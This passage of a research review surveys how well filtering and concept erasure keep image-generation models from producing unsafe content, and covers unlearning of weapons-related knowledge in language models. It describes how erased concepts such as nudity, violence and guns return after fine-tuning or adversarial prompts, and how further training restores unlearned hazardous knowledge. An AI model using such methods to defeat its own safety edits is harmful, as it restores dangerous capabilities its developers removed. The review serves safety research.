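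A model trained with a 1.2% share of unsafe pictures saw about as many of them as the 0.6% model in half the steps, and scored 20.0% on the same prompts. This suggests that the share of unsafe pictures matters more than the number seen, but the two scores differ by only 1.2 points, each has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the 0.6% model was trained only once.

Most of the rise happens at low shares. The team summarised it with a curve, in which $p$ is the unsafe share and $q$ the unsafe outputs, both in percent:

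$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

The curve completes half of its rise by 1.2%, the share in the unfiltered data, and levels off near 27%. The formula has four fitted parameters and the data include only four different shares, so the close fit is little evidence of the true shape.

The effect appeared only with the adversarial prompts, where unsafe outputs rose from 18.3% to 29.2% across the full-size models. With ordinary prompts, LlavaGuard flagged 0.5% to 1.5% of pictures from every model, with no trend, so a developer who tested only those prompts would conclude that filtering did nothing. Removing the unsafe 1.2% barely changed picture quality (an FID of 28.1 against 27.9).

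### What remained at zero

The 16.6% figure is more surprising because it comes from a model trained on no flagged pictures. Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the clean dataset in several ways and retrained from scratch each time.

| Clean training data | Images | Unsafe outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6 |
| Safe according to all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6 |
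| Safe according to LlavaGuard, smaller set | 769,000 | 15.3 |
| Safe according to all four, smaller set | 769,000 | 13.8 |
| Real photographs, safe according to LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1 |

The strictest filter discarded 14.7% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed, yet unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. Switching to real photographs increased unsafe outputs. Tripling the model's size hardly changed the rate, which was 16.3%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model composes unsafe pictures from safe ones. For example, a picture of a knife on a table and one of a frightened face would both pass a filter, but a user can prompt the model to combine them.

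The text encoder accounts for some of the unsafe output that remained after filtering. The model trained on filtered data produced unsafe pictures 14.7% of the time with CLIP in place of the default encoder, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to lose its unsafe associations. Filtering helped with every encoder. With SafeCLIP, it lowered the rate from 13.0% to 9.6%.

The team then looked for a simple "unsafe" signal in the default encoder. They computed the average difference between the embeddings of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts and removed that direction during generation. Unsafe outputs didn't fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after), and the team took this as evidence that the image network is responsible. That conclusion seems too strong, because the test rules out only one direction in the encoder, and the SafeCLIP result shows that the encoder matters a good deal.

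Fine-tuning on safe images undid much of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues trained every model further on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. The share of unsafe outputs from the 0% model rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, compared with 4.4 to 6.0 points for the other full-size models. In a shorter version of the test, the SafeCLIP model's share rose by about as much, from 9.2% to 18.6%.

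Unless the filter missed some unsafe pictures, the 0% model never learned any, so fine-tuning can't have brought them back. The paper suggests that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so it drew the prompted content more convincingly. The same might explain why newer open models produce more unsafe pictures. Across 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year.

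### Which categories depend on examples

The paper's appendix breaks the results down by category. The first column of figures gives each category's share of the 96,000 unsafe training pictures. The others give, for each full-size model, the percentage of all its outputs that LlavaGuard placed in that category.

| Category | Share of unsafe data | 0% unsafe | 1.2% | 5% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
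| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5 | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Nudity | 27.9 | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.06 | 5.07 |
| Violence | 14.3 | 4.98 | 5.47 | 6.42 | 7.11 |
| Sexual content | 13.7 | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.70 | 3.88 |
| Hate | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.99 |
| Disasters | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| Criminal planning | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
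| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

A category's share of the unsafe data didn't predict its effect. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures but added only 0.8 of the 4.1 points between the 0% and 1.2% models. Nudity made up less of the data but added 1.8 points.

Dividing the 0% column by the 1.2% column gives a rough measure of how much of each concept remains after filtering. Removing every flagged picture left 60% of the nudity, 75% of the sexual content, 78% of the weapons and 91% of the violence. The model therefore seems to depend more on examples of nudity than on examples of violence, as one would expect if violence is easier to assemble from ordinary parts. Friedrich and colleagues similarly argue that nudity requires specific visual knowledge, while hate or humiliation depends on how someone interprets a scene.

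Adding more copies of a category's pictures didn't always make it more common in the outputs either. The team added equal numbers of duplicates from each category, which raised weapons from about 0.5% of all training pictures in the 1.2% model to about 1.4% in the 9.6% model, but the share of weapons in the outputs stayed flat. Self-harm went from around 200 training pictures to more than 80,000, nearly all of them copies, and its share of outputs rose from 0.18% to 0.60%. That was an increase from only 18 pictures to 60, so the smaller categories are too noisy to rank.

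Perhaps weapons levelled off because many harmless pictures of knives and guns pass the filter, and the model learns enough from them. The paper doesn't test this.

### Could the floor be a measurement error?

The 16.6% may instead be due to unsafe training pictures that the filter missed or harmless outputs that the classifiers flagged.

The filter missed some pictures, since at least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of those that LlavaGuard passed. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the floor, but in their experiment a share of 1.2% added four points, so missed pictures could plausibly account for a few. The stricter filter lowered the floor by three points at full size and 1.5 in the smaller datasets, about what this explanation predicts. Chance could also account for part of the drop, since 0% models trained with different random seeds averaged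 from 14.5% to 19.3%. (The first row and first column of the published table of seeds are identical, which looks like a copying error.) Whatever caused the drop, most of the floor remained.

Errors in judging the outputs are a bigger worry. Two of the four classifiers labeled 9.2% of the pictures from the 0% model unsafe, while LlavaGuard labeled 16.6% of the same pictures unsafe and the fourth classifier 19.3%. Some of this difference reflects stricter or looser definitions of "unsafe", but the size of the floor still depends heavily on which classifier is used.

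Flag rates for partly trained models are also suspect. LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the 0% model's pictures a quarter of the way through training, but only 15.6% at the end, using the same prompts. A model that draws badly should be worse at drawing a convincing unsafe scene, so many of the early flags probably came from distorted bodies and other garbled shapes. In the fine-tuning experiment, too, the team had to shorten training for the SafeCLIP comparison because longer training produced artefacts that triggered the classifier.

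LlavaGuard flags only 1% of pictures from ordinary prompts, but that rate doesn't measure how often it errs on borderline pictures, such as a swimsuit or a staged fight, which adversarial prompts must produce far more often.

False alarms at a constant rate would raise every model's score equally, so they could explain much of the 16.6% but not the rise to 26.4%, which all four classifiers broadly reproduced. Some unsafe pictures probably do come from safe parts, but the true figure could be well below 16.6%. Having people check a sample of the flagged pictures would help more than adding a fifth classifier.

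### Things with names mostly disappear

Filtering worked much better in *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The team removed 11 categories from CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million captioned web images. The categories included fictional characters, famous paintings, landmarks and firearms, along with harmless things such as dogs and jeans. About 38% of the pictures contained something from at least one category. The team then prompted for specific examples by name, such as Batman or a katana. A model trained on all the pictures drew the requested thing in 29.06% of its outputs, while a model trained only on the remaining pictures did so in 0.11%, or three out of 2,695.

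The residual rate in *Pristine Models* is 0.004. The comparable rate in *No Safe Dose*, which compares models trained with and without the unsafe 1.2% of the data, is 0.81. Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of target. The name "Batman" is of little use to a model trained without any pictures paired with it, whereas a prompt for a violent scene can describe the scene's parts. The judging also differed, since the classifier in *Pristine Models* was told to answer yes only if it was absolutely certain.

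In a separate experiment, Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained a model on only the dogs and closely related categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, leaving out the other 869 categories. The residual rate was slightly higher for prompts that described a missing category without naming it (about 0.09) than for prompts that named it (about 0.03). This is weak evidence about composition, because a model trained on little except dogs has few parts to combine.

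The same experiment compares filtering with erasure. The model trained on everything drew the 869 categories correctly 67% of the time when prompted by name. Leaving them out of training cut this to 2%. Erasing them from the finished model cut it to 7% with UCE and 24% with SPEED. UCE also did more damage than filtering, since its pictures of dogs matched their captions less well than those from the model trained only on dogs.

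Filtering out 38% of the web images had a real cost, unlike filtering out 1.2%. On a benchmark of how well pictures follow detailed prompts, the score fell from 84.2 to 79.3. *Pristine Models* is an attempt to avoid that loss by learning from the restricted pictures without keeping the restricted concept:

1. A language model splits each caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" and "a dark object resting on sand".
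2. Separate sets of attention weights process the two captions, and the network adds their outputs together.
3. After training, the developer deletes the weights that processed the names of restricted things.

The remaining model should represent sand, light and dark metal but not rifles. In a toy version with handwritten digits, 5 to 9 were restricted, and only those digits had thick strokes in training. The finished model could draw a thick 4, which was absent from its training data, but not a 9. On the web images, the method raised the benchmark score to 82.3 while drawing restricted things in 1.63% of pictures, which is higher than the 0.11% from filtering but far below 29.06%.

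The approach needs the model to recombine what it learned from restricted pictures with permitted things. This could become a weakness when the target concept is itself a combination of parts. All 11 categories have members that a caption can name, but violence often has no single phrase to split off, and the details that the method tries to keep, such as how objects interact, may be the ones that make a scene violent.

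Even a concept that is truly absent may take little effort to add. For *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on nine million photographs after filtering out paintings and drawings, then fine-tuned it on 9 to 50 paintings by a single artist. When people compared the results with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name, 76.2% preferred the new model's version of the style. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the training images with the most influence were ordinary photographs, so the model may have learned much of what it needed before fine-tuning.

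## Which erased concepts come back

A model trained without any paintings can learn a painter's style from a few dozen pictures, so a model that has unlearned a style may need even fewer to produce it again. This matters most for models with public weights, because people often fine-tune them to add a pet, a product or a drawing style. Such fine-tuning can bring back the erased concept even if the new pictures are unrelated to it.

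### Can an erased model still produce the old pictures?

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the noise a model starts from rather than its prompts. The researchers used inversion, which takes an existing picture and works back to starting noise from which the model would produce it. They inverted pictures of six targets using models edited with nine erasure methods, then checked how closely each model redrew the pictures and whether the starting noise looked like ordinary random noise.

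The table shows how similar the redrawn pictures were to the originals, in decibels (higher is closer).

| Target | Unedited model | Erased models |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.21 | 34.05–34.32 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.33–32.50 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 |
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 |
| Van Gogh | 27.61 | 27.27–27.61 |

Erasure made almost no difference to how well the model could reproduce the target pictures. Reproduction quality varies by nearly seven decibels between targets, but it varies by about as much in the unedited model, so the gap reflects the pictures themselves. Smooth skin and open sky are easier to reproduce than bricks and brushstrokes. The starting noise was also about as ordinary after erasure as before, and many different starting points led to the same picture.

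Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased concepts persist in the model, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because inversion can also recover pictures that no model would have learned. When the researchers cut a photo of a church into small squares and shuffled them, a model with churches erased still roughly redrew the scrambled picture, though much less accurately than the intact photo. Much of the information must therefore come from the starting noise. The experiment shows that models can still draw the shapes and textures of a church after erasure, but not that they would draw one for a user who doesn't already have the picture.

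### Celebrities return, Iron Man mostly doesn't

Fine-tuning is a more practical test. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless pictures of roughly the same kind as the erased target. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of ten others, and after erasing cars, ships and birds, they trained on subjects such as trout and roses. They also erased unsafe content, which covered hate, self-harm, violence and harassment. The table gives the percentage of images showing the target before and after fine-tuning.

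| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14 → 95 | 0 → 10 | 19 → 99 | 55 → 84 |
| SDD | 56 → 97 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 36 | – |
| SalUn | 36 → 94 | 0 → 10 | 83 → 91 | 84 → 87 |
| SHS | 8 → 89 | 0 → 13 | 40 → 100 | 40 → 85 |
| EDiff | 0 → 69 | 0 → 37 | 0 → 100 | 32 → 88 |
| MACE | 4 → 39 | 10 → 27 | 5 → 3 | 28 → 32 |
| UCE | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 3 | 65 → 67 |
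| Mean | 17 → 69 | 1 → 15 | 21 → 62 | 51 → 74 |

(SDD has no result for unsafe content because erasing it left the model unable to draw anything.)

Celebrities are the easiest kind of concept to remove in most benchmarks, but here they came back in most images with five of the seven methods. Iron Man, who also has a distinctive name, came back in only 15% of images on average. The comparison is unfair because the team erased 100 celebrities at once but only one character, and ESD's revival rate rose sharply with the number of erased concepts, though the other six methods showed no such effect. The celebrity models also trained on 250 pictures, compared with about 40 for objects. The Iron Man figures are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each is probably based on about 30 images.

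Unsafe content may revive about as completely as celebrities do, provided that the method removed it in the first place. Its average rise was smaller, at 23 percentage points against 52 for celebrities, but most methods had removed much less of it to begin with. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose prompts whose images the Q16 classifier had flagged at least 70% of the time, so ESD's 84% after fine-tuning is probably close to the rate before any erasure. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, where ESD removed more of the unsafe content, the rate rose from 16% to 78%. The rate for celebrities on the same model rose from 29% to 93%, and the rate for Iron Man stayed at zero.

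Erased objects also appeared in response to prompts for something else. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one of the object tests. In one case, a fine-tuned model drew a car when the prompt asked for an airplane. A test that only prompts for the erased objects would miss these cases.

### Why UCE's edits last

Fine-tuning hardly changed UCE's results, even though it could adjust all of the model's weights. With training limited to the cross-attention layers, which UCE edits, the erased celebrities still appeared in less than 1% of images.

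They conjecture that UCE is stable because it maps a celebrity's name directly to something general, such as "a person", whereas MACE changes how the model processes the words around the name and then fine-tunes other weights. This seems plausible for names, since training on pictures of other people should do little to change what the model produces for "Andrew Garfield". The explanation is less useful for unsafe content, which has no single name to redirect. UCE left 65% of that content in place, so fine-tuning had little to bring back.

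Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a general explanation, based on a simplified linear model. Let $C$ be the directions in the model's internal space that belong to the erased concept, and $S$ the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. If $P_C$ and $P_S$ project onto those directions, the part of the training gradient that falls in $C$ satisfies

$$\|P_C \nabla \mathcal{L}_t\| \;\geq\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(P_S P_C P_S)}$$

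Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the amount of noise at step $t$, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest overlap between the two sets of directions. A second bound shows that a small push can have a large effect in directions where the new data varies little. They conclude that some revival is inevitable whenever $S$ and $C$ overlap at all.

The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Because it uses the smallest overlap, a single fine-tuning direction at right angles to $C$ makes the right-hand side zero. Such a direction must exist whenever $S$ has more dimensions than $C$, which is likely with varied training data. Overlap may well cause revival in real models, but UCE's results show that the type of edit also matters a great deal.

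### A golf ball and Van Gogh

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) compared how easily an erased object (golf balls) and an erased style (Van Gogh's) come back in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned each edited model in ten stages, starting with the pictures closest in meaning to the target and moving to more distant ones. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and its CLIP score came within 0.02 of the unedited model's.

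| Method | Golf ball before (%) | Returned at | Peak (%) | Van Gogh before (%) | Returned at | Peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 5 | stage 2 | 75 | 5 | stage 7 | 71 |
| ESD-x | 5 | stage 5 | 55 | 5 | never | 19 |
| Receler | 5 | never | 20 | 0 | never | 0 |
| UCE | 80 | not erased | 95 | 11 | never | 24 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many images this took. One chart maps the ten stages to 50–500 images, which would put the second stage at 100, the fifth at 250 and the seventh at 350, but the text gives 50 for the golf ball's return after ESD-u. By either count, the golf ball returned after far fewer images than the style did.

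Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to how the network stores each concept. They argue that a style depends on correlations across many layers, so fine-tuning has to reactivate many parts of the network at once. An object is stored in a more concentrated way, so fewer weights need to change. They give a similar explanation for the difference between the two versions of ESD. ESD-u alters the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, whereas ESD-x breaks the link between the words and the picture, which takes more specific training to repair.

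They didn't measure where the network stores either concept. The claim about styles comes from 2016 research on a different kind of network, and Basu and colleagues' tracing of Stable Diffusion fits it poorly. In that experiment, restoring one early self-attention layer was enough to recover style but not objects, which gives little reason to think style is more scattered than objects.

The sample is also very small, with one object and one style. Van Gogh's style was among the easiest to erase in Moon and colleagues' benchmark, and nobody knows whether Warhol's would stay erased as long. The order of the stages also matters. The golf ball returned while the model was training on the pictures most closely related to it, so unrelated data didn't revive it.

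The UCE results can't answer the question because UCE failed to erase the golf ball at all. The set-up probably caused that failure, as Aladawi and colleagues suspect, rather than anything specific to golf balls. Lu and colleagues used UCE to erase 13 concepts, including golf balls, and direct prompts then produced the erased concept in an average of 4.4% of images. Even if all of those images had shown golf balls, the rate for golf balls would have been only 57%, well below 80%.

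The 30% threshold is arbitrary too. With a threshold of 20%, Van Gogh's style might count as revived after UCE, and the golf ball after Receler. But whatever the threshold, the golf ball had a higher peak than the style with all three methods that erased both. After ESD-u the peaks were almost the same, and the concepts differed in how soon they returned.

### Why pearls protect better than tennis balls

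Aladawi and colleagues also tried to make the erasure last. Their method, PGU, adds a short round of training after the erasure:

1. The developer chooses concepts related to the target, and the program records the model's activations while it draws them.
2. For each layer, the program finds the main directions in those activations.
3. It trains the model for another 100 steps, removing from each update any part that lies along those directions.

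After ESD-u, this kept Van Gogh's style below the 30% threshold throughout, with a peak of 28.6% instead of 71.4%. If each test used about 20 images, as the rounded golf ball figures suggest, one more image in Van Gogh's style would have pushed the peak over the threshold.

The choice of related concepts made a clear difference for the golf ball. With other sports balls (tennis balls, footballs and basketballs), the golf ball returned at the third stage at best. With look-alikes such as pearls, marbles, eggs and ping-pong balls, it returned at the fifth. The look-alikes did better at all four settings the team tried.

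The likely reason is that the U-Net's activations represent shapes and textures rather than categories. A pearl is small, white, round and smooth, so drawing one uses many of the same directions as drawing a golf ball. A basketball is in the same category as a golf ball but has a different colour and texture. However, this evidence comes from a single target, and look-alikes made no difference after ESD-x, where the golf ball returned at the fifth stage with every setting.

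It is less clear why PGU works. The paper describes it as blocking the updates that would restore the concept, but the method constrains only its own 100 training steps, not any later training. Perhaps it moves the erasure into directions that fine-tuning on similar things rarely disturbs. With ESD models, the extra 100 steps of erasure training might also help by themselves, and the experiments don't test those steps without the constraint.

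The result reverses under a rival defence, Meta-Unlearning, which simulates later fine-tuning during the erasure so that relearning the target damages related concepts. With it, the golf ball never returned, while Van Gogh's style returned at the eighth stage. Aladawi and colleagues see this as further support for their account, since there are fewer ways to relearn a concentrated concept and so fewer to anticipate. Which of the two concepts is easier to recover therefore depends on the defence.

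### Guns, nudity and Van Gogh after training on a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026) gives a better comparison between concepts because the later training is the same for each one. The researchers erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. They used three common techniques: DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures; LoRA, which adds small updates to the weights; and Custom Diffusion, which changes only a small part of the network.

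The table gives the percentage of ordinary prompts that produced the target, averaged over the five methods with no special protection against fine-tuning (ESD, UCE, FMN, SPM and Co-Erasing).

| Target | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 12 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Nudity | 34 | 55 | 51 | 50 |
| Van Gogh's style | 16 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

Nudity was the hardest of the three to remove and also came back the most, rising by about 18 points on average, compared with 7 for guns and 6 for Van Gogh. Incomplete erasure doesn't fully explain this difference, because nudity also came back the most after Co-Erasing had cut all three targets to 2% or less. Fine-tuning then raised nudity to 17–30%, guns to 10–14% and Van Gogh to 8–10%. UCE's edits were stable for celebrities but not for nudity, which rose from 28% to 53–58%.

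Part of the rise in nudity could be a measurement problem. The detector counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so any change that makes the model draw people more clearly could raise the count. Friedrich and colleagues' model had never trained on flagged pictures, yet fine-tuning it on safe images also increased its unsafe outputs. Some of an increase like this may therefore not be the return of an erased concept.

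The results are mixed on whether objects revive more easily than styles. ESD had reduced both guns and Van Gogh to 2%. DreamBooth then brought guns back to 24% and Van Gogh to only 8%, but both were at 6% after LoRA and 10% after Custom Diffusion. The difference was larger with adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, whose success rate after fine-tuning rose from 20% to between 46% and 60% for guns, and from 16% to between 26% and 28% for Van Gogh. Fine-tuning may therefore make an object easier to recover with adversarial prompts without making it reappear much in response to ordinary ones.

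### Do stable attention heads explain it?

*Erased but Recoverable* proposes a different explanation for revival, based on attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside each attention layer. The researchers fine-tuned an unedited model on several subjects and ranked its heads by how little their outputs changed. When they fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than those of other heads did. They argue that if an erasure relies on changing stable heads, fine-tuning tends to move those heads' outputs back toward the original and undo the erasure.

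The paper's method, SHACE, therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and erases the concept by editing the other attention weights. After DreamBooth, guns appeared in 6% of images with SHACE, compared with 34% for a version that protected no heads. Nudity stayed at 6% or below with all three techniques, so it does not have to return at a high rate.

But protecting 30 random heads gave 4%, and so did protecting the 30 least stable ones. On ordinary prompts, then, it didn't matter which heads the method protected. Adversarial prompts favour the stable heads a little more:

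| Protected heads | Adversarial success before fine-tuning (%) | After DreamBooth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 44 |
| 30 random | 34 | 42 |
| 30 least stable | 28 | 38 |
| 30 most stable | 10 | 16 |

Protecting the most stable heads gave the lowest rate after fine-tuning, but mainly because that version was already much more robust beforehand. Fine-tuning raised the rate by 6 points with the most stable heads protected, 8 with random heads and 10 with the least stable. A simpler explanation that fits most of these results is that an erasure lasts longer when it can't change the whole model. The comparison covers only guns, so it can't explain why nudity revives more than Van Gogh's style.

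None of these defences guarantees anything against someone who fine-tunes on pictures of the erased concept itself, and the paper acknowledges this.

### Adversarial prompts across nine concepts

Some people will try to recover an erased concept without changing the model. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested how well erasure withstands such attempts on nine concepts. Their method, S-GRACE, retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts and takes about four minutes. R.A.C.E., an earlier method, also trains against such prompts. For each erasure method, the table gives the percentage of images that show the target concept, first for ordinary prompts and then for prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk.

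| Target | Unedited model, ordinary prompts | ESD | R.A.C.E. | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 38 | 29 → 85 | 20 → 80 | 12 → 73 |
| Violence | 43 | 27 → 79 | 11 → 68 | 7 → 38 |
| Nudity | 92 | 14 → 80 | 5 → 47 | 2 → 13 |
| Church | 86 | 16 → 68 | 2 → 38 | 2 → 4 |
| Parachute | 86 | 6 → 60 | 2 → 38 | 0 → 0 |
| Tench | 78 | 0 → 42 | 0 → 14 | 0 → 2 |
| Garbage truck | 84 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
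| Van Gogh | 80 | 4 → 36 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Picasso | 70 | 6 → 24 | 2 → 10 | 0 → 2 |

Concepts that still appeared with ordinary prompts after erasure also tended to be easy to recover with adversarial ones. For ESD, the rank correlation between the two percentages in the table is about 0.75. Tench is the clearest exception. ESD removed it from every image made with ordinary prompts, but adversarial prompts brought it back in 42%. Objects were again easier to recover than styles after ESD, except for the garbage truck.

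Violence and illegal activity are especially likely to come back, even with the strongest method. Yin and colleagues suggest that these concepts have more complex meanings. To erase a concept, S-GRACE first searches for adversarial prompts that represent it. For violence and illegal activity, the search drifted away from the concept in every round, so S-GRACE was training against the wrong prompts.

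That diagnosis rests largely on looking at the resulting pictures. The similarity scores don't separate the hard concepts from the easy ones, since the prompts found for churches matched their target less well (20.2) than those for violence (22.6). Yin and colleagues explain the low score for churches differently, saying that the first two rounds had already erased them and left little to find.

The classifier may also exaggerate the problem. Q16 was the classifier for violence and illegal activity, and on the unedited model the adversarial search raised the rate for violence from 43% to 100%. Some of that increase may come from pictures that Q16 flagged by mistake.

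Robustness to one attack doesn't imply robustness to another. An attack based on textual inversion recovered nudity from S-GRACE's model 60% of the time, while UnlearnDiffAtk recovered it 13% of the time. The textual inversion attack succeeded 6% of the time against STEREO, which is trained to resist such attacks.

### Are hard concepts also easy to recover?

The concepts that adversarial prompts can bring back are mostly the ones that were hard to erase in the first place. Violence, illegal activity and nudity are hard to remove and easy to bring back, while painters' styles and garbage trucks are neither. This would make sense if the difficulty of erasing a concept and the ease of recovering it both depend on how many prompts the edit fails to cover.

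When fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the concepts that were hardest to erase are not always the ones that return most strongly. Nudity is hard to remove and revives strongly, but celebrities are easy to remove and still revived almost completely after ESD, SHS and SalUn. The golf ball and Van Gogh's style appeared equally rarely after ESD-u, but one returned five stages before the other. The erasure method often mattered more than the concept. The same 100 celebrities returned in 95% of images after ESD and in fewer than 1% after UCE.

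The order for fine-tuning is much less certain than the order for adversarial prompts. No experiment here erased a celebrity, a style, an object and nudity one at a time with the same method and then fine-tuned each resulting model on the same pictures. *Erased but Recoverable* comes closest, but it doesn't include celebrities, which are the main reason to think the two orders differ.

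## Dangerous knowledge in language models

Recovery matters even more when the erased knowledge could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, because one person who restores it could do a lot of harm. Unlearning can lower a language model's scores on questions about such knowledge close to chance, but a modest amount of further training brings the knowledge back. Leaving the relevant text out of the training data has a longer-lasting effect, although the model can still use the information when a user supplies it.

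Dangerous knowledge differs from a visual concept because it is a body of facts and skills with no clear boundary. The same virology helps people develop vaccines and weapons. Researchers can't tell from a picture whether a model has this knowledge, so they have to ask it questions and mark the answers. The model can also answer correctly without having learned the relevant fact, by reasoning from ordinary biology or ruling out implausible options.

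### What the WMDP questions measure

Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions cover subjects such as virology, genetic engineering and the history of bioweapons. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, and the chemistry questions run from obtaining materials to using a weapon.

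To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, the team asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material and removed anything sensitive from the public questions. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private. Models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones. But Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

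Many questions are also easy to guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Three language models given only the options scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the total.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) judged that 20 of a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command compresses files. It calculated that a model that lost only its dangerous knowledge would still score about 30%, so lowering the score to 25% would mean removing harmless knowledge too.

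### How RMU disturbs hazardous text

Li and colleagues also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which many later studies use as a baseline. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text so that later layers can't use them, rather than training the model to give wrong answers.

Like ESD, RMU uses a frozen copy of the model and a copy in training. At the start, the program picks a random direction $u$ and a number $c$ that sets how large the disturbance should be. For each token (word-piece) $t$ of a hazardous text, it pulls the activations at one chosen layer toward $c\,u$:

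$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \,\in\, \text{hazardous}}\,\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\|^2$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation in the copy in training. A second term keeps activations on harmless text close to those of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}}\,\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\|^2$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, and training changes only three layers. The hazardous text consists of biology papers and documents from GitHub, and the harmless text comes from Wikipedia.

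The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after RMU. MMLU is a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The "left" columns give the share of the above-chance score that remained, $(\text{after}-25)/(\text{before}-25)$.

| Model | Biology | Left | Cybersecurity | Left | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 0.16 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 0.17 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
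| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 0.11 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 0.16 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 0.18 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 0.21 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Biology scores fell about twice as far as cybersecurity scores, but mostly because the models started with higher scores in biology. On all three models, RMU left a slightly larger share of the above-chance score in cybersecurity than in biology, and the harmless questions may explain even that difference. If Zephyr kept its original accuracy on those questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 28.0%, almost exactly its actual score after RMU.

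Three older methods, tested only on Zephyr, gave mixed results on which domain is harder to erase. SCRUB left 0.49 of the above-chance score in biology and 0.75 in cybersecurity. SSD and LLMU removed more in cybersecurity, where SSD left 0.53 (against 0.65 in biology) and LLMU left 0.76 (against 0.89). All three also did much more damage than RMU, cutting MMLU scores to between 41% and 51%.

RMU mostly damaged knowledge of subjects close to the dangerous ones. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attribute this to the harmless text used to preserve the model's other knowledge, since general Wikipedia articles give the method little information about where virology stops being dangerous. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without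 them, because texts too similar to the target could teach the model the unlearned material again. Amara and colleagues found a similar problem in image models, where protecting tigers and panthers gradually brought back the erased concept of cats.

### Do biology, chemistry and cybersecurity differ?

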